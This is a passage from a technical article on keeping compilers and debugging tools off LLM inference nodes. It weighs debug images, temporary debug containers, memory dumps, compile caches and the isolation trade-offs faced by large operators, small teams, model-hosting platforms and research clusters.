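Soon after SGLang adopted its smaller runtime image, a developer reported that `zsh`, a shell for typing commands, no longer worked. This was only a nuisance, because the image still had another shell, bash. A stricter image may have no shell, debugger or network tools, and a read-only file system also prevents an engineer from adding logging to the server's code. There seem to be no published measurements of how much longer repairs take on such nodes.

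The simplest remedy is a second image with the same packages as the production image plus the missing tools. An engineer runs it on a spare node of the same GPU type, without user data or production credentials, and tries to reproduce the fault. SGLang publishes both a full and a runtime image of each stable release, so its users get something close to this without extra work. A team that builds its own needs storage for the second image and at least one spare node of each GPU type.

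Some faults appear only under real traffic, for instance when a particular mix of long and short requests fills the GPU's memory. To diagnose these faults, the team has to decide in advance what the server records, such as request lengths, memory use and the name of each kernel that fails. Recording full prompts would make more faults reproducible, but it would also copy private data into the log system.

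Kubernetes lets an administrator attach a temporary container with debugging tools to a running pod. This is often the quickest way to examine a live fault, but it removes much of the protection that separation provides while the container is running, because the tools may be able to read the server's memory. Only a few people should therefore have this permission, and it should expire after each use, with each use recorded. The operator can stop sending new requests to the pod before attaching the container, and delete the pod afterwards so that no tools or altered processes remain.

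A memory dump is a copy of everything in the server's memory. It can contain users' prompts, keys and part of the model, so engineers should analyse it on a machine as well protected as the inference node.

### Partial designs for different operators

A large operator with a few models has the least reason to compromise on separation. It spreads the cost of each build over many replicas and can afford to keep build workers idle for urgent fixes. The most useful exception is a small pool of nodes that are allowed to compile, so that staff can try a new model on its release day. The pool should serve only test traffic. If paying users send prompts to it, those prompts are exposed to whatever the pool downloads, and those users get weaker protection than others using the same product.

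For a small team, maintaining the software may cost more than the computing. Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried to build and maintain their own packages for running vLLM on AMD GPUs. They described the workload as significant and expected frequent package changes to cause errors and incompatibilities. They looked instead to AMD's ready-made vLLM image, which had shrunk from more than 20 GB to 7.7 GB compressed.

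Such a team can still copy the official image into its own registry, fix the digest, wait before adopting new versions and block outbound connections. It can mount the weights read-only and give each node a private compile cache. Nothing installs packages in production, and the team doesn't need GPU build workers. The compilers stay on the nodes, so an alert for compiler processes is little use, and an intruder can leave code in a node's cache that will run at the next start. The team also depends on the publisher's build, which failed users of LiteLLM's official image in October 2026.

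Platforms that serve customers' own models can't prepare every kernel in advance, because customers may upload a new model at any time. Many of those models rarely run. In the example, building one variant uses 2.7 GPU-hours and each later start saves half a GPU-hour, so the build uses more GPU time than it saves if the model starts fewer than six times per release.

Baseten warns that a file in its shared cache folder may be missing when another replica tries to read it, so customers must always provide a fallback. For compiled code, the fallback is to compile again, so every replica keeps its compilers. When a customer uploads a model, a platform could instead run a separate compile job on a machine that holds none of that customer's prompts or serving keys, then give the replicas read-only access to the result. The customer would wait longer before the first request.

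For rarely used models, the platform can reasonably let the replica compile if it isolates each customer in a separate virtual machine and never shares compiled code between customers. A malicious package could still read the prompts and keys of the customer who installed it, but the design protects other customers as long as the isolation between virtual machines holds.

Separation is hardest on research clusters because their users write and compile new code all day. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of start-up delays in large training jobs, describes a production system where each job first installs any packages missing from its container image. All the machines also fetch the image at the same time, which strains the network and the registry. Updating the code of a running job repeats part of this set-up. If 100 machines with eight GPUs each spend two minutes installing packages, a single start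 uses nearly 27 GPU-hours. For large jobs, preparing a complete image beforehand is worthwhile even without the security benefit.

Taking compilers away from researchers would stop much of their work, so the boundary has to go around the research cluster rather than each node. Researchers can install packages through an internal mirror that delays new releases, and use short-lived credentials that work only for their own project. The cluster should hold no production keys or live user data. When a research model is ready for the public, the team rebuilds the model's server software in the build environment and deploys it to separate inference nodes.

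This arrangement gives up a lot of security inside the cluster. A malicious package can read any weights and training data that its user can read, and on a shared machine it may reach other people's jobs. It can also alter a model during training, and rebuilding the server software doesn't undo the change. Teams that plan to release a model should therefore run its final training from a fixed, approved image, on machines where nobody can install packages during the run.
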